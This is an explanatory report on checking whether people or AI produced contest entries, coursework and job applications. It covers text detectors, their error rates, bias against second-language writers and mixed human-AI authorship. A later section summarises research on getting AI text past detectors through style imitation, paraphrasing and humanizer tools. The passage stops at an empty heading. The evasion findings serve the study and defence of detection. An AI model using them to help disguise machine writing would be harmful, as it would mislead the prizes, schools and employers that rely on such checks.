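# Verifying human versus machine work in contests, exams and hiring

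## What does it mean to certify that a person did the work?

Verifying human work means checking that a person, and not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, produced what someone has submitted for a prize, a grade or a job. This became a pressing problem once anyone could get a fluent essay or a working program from a chatbot, and it now extends to pictures. The clearest evidence of the need for verification comes from universities. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates for HEPI, a higher-education think tank. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Much of this use was mild, such as having a concept explained, but 12% had put AI text straight into an assignment, up from 3% in 2024.

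"A person did the work" can mean several different things, and a contest, a university and an employer do not need to certify the same one.

### Words, ideas and skill

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic then reported that Pangram, a commercial detector, had marked the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. A detector is a program that estimates from a finished text or image alone whether AI produced it. Kundizeza denied using AI, and the prize let the award stand after a review, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). He also said that characters and setting came from his own life, but that doesn't settle the dispute over who chose the words, since anyone can type their memories into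 a chatbot and have it write the story.

A lecturer who sets an essay on the causes of inflation wants the student to work out an argument. The statistics blogger Jessica, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, calls education the most obvious case where it matters "who strung the words together", because it is very hard to teach people to think if they don't write their ideas down themselves. The words matter here as a sign of the thinking. The lecturer needs to know who had the ideas, since a student can take an argument from a chatbot and rewrite every sentence without working out the argument.

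Finally, suppose an employer emails a programming exercise to a candidate, who has two hours to do it at home. The employer will use the code only to predict what the candidate can do once hired, so it needs to know whether this particular candidate has the skill. If the candidate's sister wrote the solution, a human did the work, but the employer learns nothing about the candidate's ability. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) draws the same distinction for texts, separating proof that some human composed a document from proof of which human did.

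A person may write the words of a document without having come up with its ideas, or the reverse, and detectors differ in which of these they pick up. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built IdeaLens, a detector that works from an outline of a document's content, largely stripped of its wording, and compared it with Pangram. They had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves. Pangram flagged 8% of the results and IdeaLens flagged 68%. When AI systems instead wrote documents from full human outlines, Pangram flagged 92.4% and IdeaLens 6.8%. Fifty stories is a small sample, and IdeaLens still missed about a third of them, but the gap between the detectors is far too wide to be noise. An organisation that checks only the wording therefore learns little about who came up with the ideas.

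Sometimes nobody disputes that AI was used. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as wholly AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Rajendhran and colleagues report that the editor of the *Journal*'s opinion pages defended the piece by saying that what matters is whether it reflects the author's original argument.

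Jessica puts rough numbers on the trouble this causes for a scientific conference that cares about ideas but uses a word detector. Suppose 40% of authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing, 40% leave both largely to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A near-perfect detector flags almost everyone in the last two groups and almost nobody else. Two-thirds of the flagged papers, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), therefore come from authors who let AI do the thinking, while the other third contain the author's own ideas. Jessica admits that the proportions are guesses, but making the detector more accurate would not help, because it already identifies AI writing almost perfectly.

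### Drawing the line before checking it

AI help comes in degrees. At one end is the spelling checker. Further along, a system polishes the grammar and phrasing of a finished draft, or translates it from another language. It may suggest ideas or an outline that a person then writes up. It may write a draft that a person edits. At the far end it writes everything and the entrant adds a name. (The order is loose. An outline leaves no AI wording behind, yet for the inflation essay it may be worse than a translation.)

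Organisations set very different limits on AI help. The 2027 Caine Prize bars AI-translated stories and AI-generated text, even if a writer has since edited or rewritten it, but allows spelling and grammar tools, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). The London School of Economics' rules for a 2026 master's essay competition also forbid AI text and allow grammar checks, but they let entrants use AI to create the outline. They therefore restrict help with wording more than help with ideas, though one might have expected the opposite in an academic contest. Applicants for Australian research grants may use AI to test ideas and improve language and still count as authors, as Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council* describes. Pitcher Festival's *Young Pitcher Competition 2026 AI Use Policy & Best-Practice Guide*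 permits AI for ideas, writing, design and images, provided that competitors declare which tools they used and how much of the work relied on them.

An organisation cannot assume that entrants agree with it about which uses of AI are acceptable. In the HEPI survey, 43% of students thought it acceptable to have AI structure their thoughts for assessed work, 23% to include AI text after editing it, and 15% to include AI text directly. No use of AI on the list was acceptable to as many as two-thirds of students.

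A check on whether someone followed a rule can't be right or wrong until the rule exists. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) show this in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every human and AI edit, and kept 362 texts. On average, about half of a text came from the AI, and authorship switched between person and machine some 23 times. One way to classify such a text is to call it AI-made if the share of its tokens (words or pieces of words) that came from the AI reaches a cut-off, which the researchers write as τ. Nothing in the text settles which cut-off is correct, but the choice can change the result. A text that is 40% AI counts as AI-made at τ = 0.1 and as human at τ = 0.5.

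The choice of rule also changes the measured error rate. Dycke and colleagues scored Pangram sentence by sentence on the same texts under two rules. The first counted any mainly AI-written sentence as a violation, and Pangram wrongly flagged 33.5% of the sentences that counted as human. The second allowed AI sentences that came from requests to polish the language, and the figure rose to 60.1%.

This problem is worst with light editing. In one collection of human essays that Rajendhran and colleagues tested, Pangram flagged 54.6% after an AI system had made only minor corrections, and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the original content. A prize with the Caine rules might well want to disqualify the rewritten essays but would accept many of the corrected ones. *Humanly* (2026), which describes a writing platform that logs AI use, explains that a detector cannot tell from the final text alone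 whether AI polished or translated a human draft, as the rules may permit, or a person edited an AI draft. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reaches a similar result with commercial detectors and published abstracts, and adds that people still learning English face a compounded risk when they use AI to translate. It recommends clear rules on AI use, backed by evidence of how the author worked.

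### What each kind of check observes

Detectors analyse only the finished work, so they are cheap to run, and an organisation, journalist or rival can use one without the author's cooperation.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that an AI provider adds to its system's output and can later test for. A check can then look for this signal instead of relying on a guess about style, but only output from systems that add a watermark can contain one.

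Process records show how someone made a work. They include keystroke logs, version histories, drafts and, for pictures, layered files. After accusations of AI use in 2026, the organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize examined drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, according to Tashfia (2026), in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*. Such records can show whether a text was written over weeks or pasted in all at once. They are less effective at detecting copy-typing, where a person retypes text that an AI wrote.

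Supervision, or proctoring, means watching the person work, either in a room or remotely by camera and software. It is the natural check for the job test because it can link a performance to a named individual. It works much better for a two-hour exam than for writing a novel.

An honor system relies on the person's word. From 2027, the Caine Prize will require an AI declaration for every story that publishers submit and another from each shortlisted writer. A declaration can cover things no instrument detects, including where an idea came from, but dishonest entrants can sign one as easily as honest entrants.

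### Counting the mistakes

Any check that sorts work into "AI" and "human" can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is human work that the check labels as AI-made. A false negative is AI-made work that it labels as human or fails to flag. Across 19 evaluations on texts that were either wholly human or wholly AI, IdeaLens flagged 91.1% of the AI texts and 0.6% of the human ones. Rounded to whole texts, a batch of 100 of each would come out like this:

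| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human texts | 1 (false positive) | 99 |
| 100 AI texts | 91 | 9 (false negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of human work that a check wrongly flags as machine work. Even a low rate produces many false flags when the check covers many papers. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes a projection that Vanderbilt University made after the software company Turnitin launched an AI detector with a reported false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software the year before. If humans had written all of them, the detector would have falsely flagged about 750 at that rate. Vanderbilt switched the detector off.

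A detector gives each work a score and flags the work if its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers false positives and raises false negatives. Rajendhran and colleagues set their threshold by running the detector on about 80,000 documents labelled as human-written and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceeded. For IdeaLens, this was an estimated AI probability of 86.3%, well above the 50% mark for "more likely than not".

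Researchers often use AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold for flagging. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI-made item above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still produce unusable flags if its threshold is badly set. In tests by Dycke and colleagues, a simple method called Log Rank, which scores a text by how predictable its words are to a language model, reached a respectable AUROC of 0.825 but flagged 98.6% of the texts that counted as human (those less than half AI).

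The last term is the base rate, the share of all submissions that are AI-made. It is 50% in the table by design, but in a real contest nobody knows it. The base rate strongly affects how much a flag proves about one person, because when it is low, false flags can equal or outnumber true ones.

### Why human origin is harder to prove

Machine origin can leave positive evidence, such as a watermark, a chatbot's reply pasted whole into the version history, or a saved conversation, and one solid find may be enough to establish it. Human origin leaves no equivalent mark in the finished text, so an organisation can only look for traces of a machine, and a failure to find any is only as reliable as the search.

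Passing the check is some evidence that a person wrote the text. In the table, the detector does not flag 108 texts, and 9 of those are AI-made, so a text that passes has about an 8% chance of being AI-made, down from 50% before the check. But that figure applies only to texts like those in the test. It no longer applies if an entrant who expects a check uses a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

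Better detectors may narrow the gap, though researchers disagree about how far. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* argues that detection from finished text faces a theoretical barrier as AI writing becomes statistically similar to human writing, while Dycke and colleagues think reliable detection is still feasible. But even a reliable detector of AI wording can miss a borrowed idea that a person has put into their own words. Of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines, 46 passed Pangram, and those results were correct about the prose because people had written it.

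Records of the work in progress come closer to positive evidence of a human author, and the two story prizes relied on them. The Commonwealth organisers concluded that AI had not been used in the winning stories. The Caine Prize, after interviews and a forensic analysis of drafts, wrote that its review "found no evidence" that AI had produced the story. The Caine Prize's wording is more careful, because drafts and timestamps can show that a person spent weeks on a text but not where each sentence came from.

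## How do text detectors decide, and how often are they wrong about ordinary writing?

Most text detectors follow one of two designs. Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and AI writing from many examples. Among the best-known commercial products, Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on predictability, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested all three in June 2026.

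### Measuring how predictable a text is

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Chatbots mostly pick from the likely ones, so their writing tends to be predictable to other language models too. People use unlikely words more often.

Perplexity puts a number on this. For each token in the text, the detector looks up the probability that the model gave it and converts that to bits of surprise. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with 1/4 carries 2 bits, one with 1/8 carries 3, and so on. The detector averages the bits over the whole text and raises 2 to the power of that average. For a text of T tokens:

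Perplexity = 2^(average bits), where average bits = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(token t, given the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. They carry 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The tokens of another phrase get 0.25, 0.03125, 0.5 and 0.0625. That makes 2, 5, 1 and 4 bits, an average of 3 and a perplexity of 8, as if the model had faced eight equally likely tokens at every step. A detector that flags everything with a perplexity under 5 would call the first phrase AI-made and the second human. (In practice detectors turn the scale round, so that a higher score still means "more like AI".)

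In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same questions. The median was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. On a second set of questions, with Mistral-7B writing the AI answers, the medians were 40 and 18. Perplexity alone gave an AUROC of about 0.89 to 0.93, which means that in roughly one out of ten pairs of a human and an AI text, the human text looked more like AI. Using a larger model to compute perplexity made little difference. GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text, since people tend to mix plain sentences with odd ones.

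Perplexity also depends on the topic. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a beekeeper on a submarine, the words "hive" and "periscope" will appear close together, which language models rate as unlikely, and the story may look human for that reason alone. Binoculars, a method that Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by using two language models. The first measures the average surprise of the text, as before. The second predicts each next token, and the program uses the first model to calculate how surprising those predictions would be on average. This gives a baseline for how surprising a machine's word choices would be at each point in the text. The Binoculars score is the surprise of the actual text divided by this baseline, and a low score points to AI.

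An example with invented figures shows how the method works. The AI's submarine story averages 3 bits against a baseline of 4, which is high because almost any continuation of such a story is hard to predict. Its score is 3 / 4 = 0.75. A person's plain account of a rainy day averages 1.5 bits against a baseline of 1.5, so it scores 1. Raw perplexity gets both texts wrong, because lower values suggest machine writing and the AI story comes out at 8 while the human account comes out at 2.8. The ratio correctly gives the AI story the lower score.

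### Learning from examples

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts that people certainly wrote, usually from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and has AI systems write a counterpart to each. The counterparts need to match the originals in topic and length. AI answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a classifier trained on unmatched texts could score well by measuring length alone. Baidya and colleagues therefore paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count.

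The developer then takes an existing language model, adds a final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and trains the combined model on the pairs until the number is high for AI texts and low for human ones. The developer doesn't specify which features of the writing should count.

Detectors can learn misleading patterns from their training data, and this can be hard to notice. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), an account of how Pangram builds its product, describes an early version trained partly on Wikipedia. The human articles in the dataset contained garbled phonetic spellings of names, and the classifier learned to look for them. It did very well on test articles from the same dataset but very badly on Wikipedia articles that staff had collected by hand.

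Emi writes that ordinary training gets a classifier to about 99% accuracy because most texts are easy to classify. The hard ones include texts by people who happen to write like a chatbot. Pangram looks for these by hard-negative mining. It runs the classifier over very large collections of human writing, picks out the texts wrongly flagged as AI, generates a similar-sounding AI text for each, and retrains on both. During training, it also penalises errors on human texts much more heavily than errors on AI texts. The company does this deliberately to reduce false positives, even though the classifier then misses more AI writing.

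Detectors score long documents in segments. Pangram (2026) notes in its version 3.3 model card that a change to how it divides longer documents affects only those over 450 words. A detector can therefore mark most of a story as AI without flagging a poem quoted in it, as happened with "The Blue Fighter".

Trained classifiers are weakest on writing unlike their training examples. Baidya and colleagues trained five of them on the ChatGPT answers, and all five had an AUROC above 0.99 on further answers from the same collection. They then tested the classifiers on the other set, in which people on Reddit explain things in simple language and Mistral-7B answers the same questions. A classifier based on RoBERTa still ranked the texts well (AUROC 0.97), but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80%. One based on DeBERTa fell from 89% to 57%, barely better than chance, because it gave the average human text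 an AI score of 0.85. Both still ranked texts by how AI-like they were, but the old threshold was now in the wrong place. These research models were trained on a narrow range of text, and commercial developers use far more varied text. Still, an organisation that receives an unusual kind of submission can't assume that a published error rate will apply to it.

Some people skip detectors and ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text. This worked worse than training a classifier in every setting Baidya and colleagues tried. GPT-4o-mini, scoring texts against a list of seven features, reached an AUROC of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.91 on the other. The smallest models performed close to chance, and Mistral-7B did no better than chance at recognising its own answers. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

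### Writers working in a second language

The best-known finding against detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. According to Do, the detectors flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-made, but did far better on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

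Perplexity explains how this could happen. Someone writing carefully in a second language tends to use common words and safe sentence patterns, which a language model can predict easily. The resulting essay has low perplexity, like the phrase that scored 2.8, so a detector that uses a simple threshold will flag it no matter who wrote it.

Detectors have changed a lot since then, and newer evidence is more favourable to some of them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in the first three of six admissions cycles had almost no chance to use ChatGPT, because the last of those deadlines fell one day after its release. GPTZero flagged virtually none of their essays, and the researchers found no evidence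 of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken a language test.

In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. This gap was absent before chatbots were available, so most of it probably reflects a real difference in chatbot use rather than bias in the detector. The result has limits. Isley and colleagues counted an essay only if GPTZero classed it as AI-written with high confidence, and applicants to a competitive American master's program probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates. GPTZero also gave the researchers free access to its software.

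Free, openly available detectors are a different matter. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them, with their standard settings, on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. The manuscripts came from an editing company, Wordvice, which employs one of the three researchers. On those from 2018 to 2022, the share wrongly flagged ran from almost none to all of them:

| Open detector | Type | Human manuscripts flagged |
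|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language-model probabilities | 25.2% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Language-model probabilities | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Two language models | 0.0% |

There was no comparison group of native writers, so these rates can't show that the detectors treat second-language writing worse than other academic writing. A rate of 100% more likely means the standard threshold is useless for such texts, a problem Log Rank also had in the tests by Dycke and colleagues. A low rate isn't enough on its own, since a detector that never flags anything would also score 0%.

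Park and colleagues compared each manuscript before and after a native-speaking editor had corrected it. If awkward or limited English were the main cause of false flags, editing should have reduced them. After editing, the false-flag rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT. Some detectors are therefore more likely to flag a polished text than a clumsy one, and a writer who pays for professional editing can end up worse off. The explanation that limited vocabulary causes false flags fits the 2023 result but doesn't fit every detector.

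The severe bias found in 2023 does not seem to be inherent to detectors, because one leading commercial product did not show it for one group of fairly advanced writers. A school that picks a free detector off the internet has no assurance that it is also free of this bias.

### Error rates on unaltered text

By 2025 the independent audits of the ChatGPT era's first months were out of date and covered tools built on antiquated techniques, in the view of Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The two economists ran a new one. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from six sources: novels, news, blogs, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four AI models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then each wrote a counterpart to every passage. With the same cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, the results were:

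| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed (range over the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open, trained on GPT-2 text) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa's low miss rate is worthless, since it flagged almost everything. Originality.ai's rates look bad mainly because 0.5 is a poor cut-off for it. Jabarian and Imas also computed the best possible threshold for each detector and genre, and with those Originality.ai missed no more than about 5% of AI passages in any category. Those figures flatter all the detectors, though, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same texts that they then scored. Pangram's best threshold came out at 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and no contest could know that in advance. (They propose that institutions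 instead fix the highest false positive rate they will accept and adjust each detector to it.)

The AI models in that study were more than a year old by the time Epoch AI ran its test. Epoch AI gathered 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 established writers, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all from before 2022. It then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from basic prompts of a few words, on topics such as a lost dog. It used each product's verdict at the default setting rather than choosing thresholds itself. This is closer to what a teacher or contest organiser would see.

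Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. A story prize that relied on it would wrongly flag nearly one human entry in ten if its entrants wrote like these authors. On AI text written from plain prompts, Pangram missed no passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Ordinary prose from newer models was therefore no harder to detect, but the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages when the same models imitated a particular author.

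Companies publish error rates for their own products that are far too low for tests of this size to confirm. Emi puts Pangram's false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 25,000 for academic essays. For the newer Pangram 4, the company reports a rate of about 1 in 24,000, based on a million samples of English web text, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. Emi also lists competitors' self-reported rates: 0.51% for Turnitin on academic writing, 1% for GPTZero and 0.2% for Copyleaks.

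A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 495 passages, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs a far larger sample. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) comes closest to providing one. It tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, before AI text had spread across the web. Pangram 4 flagged two, or about 1 in 10,000, but two cases are too few to tell whether the company's figure of 1 in 24,000 is too optimistic. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, almost 8%, and Pangram 4 found no trace of AI in any of those. Pangram 4 was much less sensitive outside English, where it caught 70.8% of the AI texts, though the open detector caught only 36.3%.

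Vendors' figures for each other's products deserve the least trust. Emi reports that Pangram measured GPTZero's false positive rate at 2.01%, about three times the rate Jabarian and Imas found. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave Originality.ai a rate of 9.24%, while Jabarian and Imas found 0.1% and Epoch AI found 4%. Some of the disagreement is innocent, because companies update their detectors often and the samples differed in genre. But the figures for Originality.ai differ almost a hundredfold, and the right one depends on the version, the threshold and the kind of text.

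### Short and formulaic writing

Each token adds a little evidence, so a short text may not contain enough for a detector to judge it. When Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 13% of the AI-written product reviews, compared with at most 5% across all lengths. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages. Pangram performed better, but wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short product reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews. Two-sentence answers on a job application are about this short.

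The false positive rate also varies by genre. Pangram's own figures are 0.004% for academic essays, 0.009% for short stories, 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes. Recipes are short, have few full sentences and follow a set pattern, which leaves little room for personal style. Emi advises against using the product on bullet points, outlines, mathematics, single sentences or template-based writing.

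Earlier detectors also wrongly flagged some formulaic academic prose. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites 2023 studies in which literature reviews were especially likely to be misflagged and the false-flag rate exceeded 8% for some types of medical journal. Epoch AI's results suggest that modern commercial detectors largely avoid this error on published science, probably because so much of it is available to train on. Reference letters and grant forms are just as formulaic but much harder to collect, so detectors may still misflag them.

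### Text with two authors

All the figures so far come from passages that were wholly human or wholly AI, but much real writing is a mixture. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company, put 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin. It flagged none of the wholly human essays.

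The percentages were less reliable. When AI had written 15% to 40% of an essay, Turnitin often overstated the share, and when AI had written 70% to 100%, it understated it. Turnitin replied that its scores still rise with the amount of AI text, and that artificially mixed essays may not resemble real ones. The company also said that it doesn't report shares of AI writing below 20%. This protects students from small errors but also hides small amounts of real AI use.

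Part of the difficulty is that detectors are less reliable on short passages than on whole documents. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reported that Turnitin put its false positive rate that year at about 4% for single sentences and about 1% for whole documents, and said errors were more common where human and AI writing met. A single sentence gives a detector little text to judge, and the sentences around it affect the result. Pangram's model card for version 3.1 states that where short stretches of human and AI text alternate, its detector may label the passage AI-assisted but cannot identify which words or sentences are AI-written.

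Human text edited by AI is even harder to classify, because no sentence is entirely human or entirely machine-written. According to eesel AI, Pangram tested version 4 of its detector on student writing polished by Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini, and the detector labelled only 0.01% as fully AI-generated, down from 0.18% for the previous version. At face value, this means that using a grammar tool carries almost no risk for students.

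Independent results are very different. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged about 80% of academic texts that an AI system had refined, and GPTZero flagged about 49%. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 changed these rates by only a few points, so a badly chosen cut-off doesn't explain them. Rajendhran and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged more than half of a set of essays with minor AI corrections.

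The tests used different versions of Pangram and different amounts of editing, and they also counted different results. Pangram's 0.01% covers only "fully AI" verdicts. It excludes polished essays labeled partly AI or AI-assisted, arguably rightly, since an AI did assist. A contest that treats any mention of AI in the verdict as grounds for suspicion will flag many more writers who used AI to polish their essays than the 0.01% suggests.

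### Can people tell?

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited people who often use chatbots for their own writing and asked them to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. A majority vote of five such readers got one article wrong. That rivals the best detectors, and readers can also explain their judgements, which a score between 0 and 1 does not do. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can do this but doubt that it could scale to the amount of text that needs checking. Having five attentive readers per entry is feasible for a shortlist of ten stories but not for 10,000 job applications.

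The people who read submissions for a living do not necessarily have this skill. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably human and half probably AI, on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Their AUROC was 0.70, better than guessing but far short of commercial detectors. Of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero had classed about a third as human. (GPTZero's verdicts served as the truth here, so any mistakes of its own are built into the result.)

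The officers also gave lower quality marks to essays they suspected. The marks were lower even after the researchers adjusted for the measured quality of the writing, the applicant's background and whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI. The suspicion itself lowered the mark, and officers could suspect an applicant who had written every word. The program had not screened essays with a detector and had no system for penalising AI use, yet applicants with AI-written essays were admitted less often than similar applicants without them. An organisation that rejects detectors because of their false positives may therefore still get false positives from its readers, whose guesses are less accurate and leave no score for an applicant to challenge.

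## How well do text detectors hold up when someone tries to evade them?

Detectors' low error rates on ordinary AI text come from tests in which nobody tried to evade them. An entrant who expects a check may try to make AI text look human, usually in one of four ways. In style imitation, the AI writes like a particular person from the start. In paraphrasing, a machine rewrites finished AI text. Humanizers are paraphrasing tools sold specifically for getting past detectors. In hand editing, a person changes the AI's words. Recent studies have tested commercial detectors against imitation and humanizers, but research on paraphrasing relies mostly on open detectors and older AI text, and hardly anyone has measured the effect of hand editing.

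### Style imitation

Besides its plain prompts, Epoch AI had the same three models write in the style of each of its 99 authors, which produced another 297 passages. The detectors missed far more of these than of the plainly prompted text:

| Detector | All imitations missed | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
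| Originality.ai | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Genre matters more than the choice of detector. Pangram and GPTZero still caught nearly all the imitated fiction, which is reassuring for a story prize, but each missed about a quarter of the scientific passages. This may be because scientific papers follow strict conventions, so an imitator has less personal style to get wrong.

Miss rates also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Pangram missed 5% of the imitations from two of the models and 20% of those from the third. For scientific writing, its miss rate ranged from 12% to 48%, though each figure is based on only 33 passages. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts (part human, part AI) as misses. If an organisation treated "Mixed" as a reason to look further, the overall miss rate would fall to about 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

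### Paraphrasing

Running AI text through a second AI system can make it easier to detect. Baidya and colleagues took 200 AI answers from each of their two datasets and had a small language model rewrite them, first lightly and then heavily. They scored every version with the five classifiers they had trained on ChatGPT's answers. After light rewriting, AUROC rose in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and dataset. In the other, it fell from 0.990 to 0.951 for the classifier based on DistilBERT, although the paper says it never fell. They attribute the increases to the rewriting model adding its own patterns to those already in the text.

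Heavy rewriting was more effective at evading detection. AUROC fell below its original level in eight of the ten combinations, by varying amounts. On the ChatGPT dataset, the RoBERTa classifier still flagged 91% of the heavily rewritten answers, while DistilBERT's share fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. Both the AI answers and the rewriting model are weak by current standards, so we can infer little from these figures about what a 2026 model could do.

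A detector's AUROC can also rise even when it catches fewer AI texts in practice. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine open detectors on text from a 2023 research paraphraser. AUROC rose for five of them, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, all nine caught fewer AI texts than before. Binoculars' AUROC, for instance, rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while the share of AI texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%.

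A small invented example shows how paraphrasing can raise AUROC while the detector catches fewer AI texts. Four human texts score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the detector flags anything above 10. Five AI texts score 3, 3, 12, 12 and 12, so it catches three. The two that score 3 rank below most of the human texts, which lowers AUROC to 0.7. Paraphrasing then makes the AI scores more alike, at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 12. Every AI text now ranks above every human one, so AUROC is a perfect 1, but the detector catches only one of the five. A contest that flags entries at a fixed threshold would therefore miss more AI texts after paraphrasing, despite the higher AUROC.

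Shill and Nandi cite one paraphraser, trained specifically to beat detectors, that cut the average share of AI texts detectors caught to 0.1% at the same 1% false positive rate.

### Humanizers

Commercial humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited 363 outputs from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard, on which 11 tools had each rewritten the same 33 AI-written texts. Seven commercial detectors had given each output a probability of being human. Averaged over texts and detectors, the tools' scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. Nine tools averaged 0.60 or more, while the other two averaged below 0.2, meaning that detectors still mostly classified their output as AI-written.

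The audit mainly examined how rewriting affected the content. A program listed the numbers, names and quoted phrases in each source text and checked whether they survived. Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one such detail, and each tool changed or lost something in 35% to 65% of those 20.

Quoted phrases account for much of this, and only 6 of the 15 in the sources were statements by named people. Most of the others were text such as sample lines for a cover letter, which a writer may reword without making anything false. The tools altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the documents. The samples are small, and the program wrongly passed some rewrites and wrongly flagged others. For example, it passed a rewrite that turned advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", because the number 2 also appeared elsewhere in the text.

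The tools that evaded detectors best also tended to distort the facts most, but the trend is too weak to rule out chance, and the two tools that evaded worst still altered details in about half the documents. An organisation therefore can't rely on errors to reveal humanized text. Wang and colleagues also tested an openly available humanizer on American government prose full of figures, and it lost at most about 1% of the names and less than 3% of the numbers.

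That second test also included Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked it who had produced the text. It separated the human originals from the humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.65 to 0.69 for four open detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5 it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI-made, an error rate far too high for anyone to act on its results. Humanizing the text made it harder for Jev to detect but easier for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

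### Editing by hand

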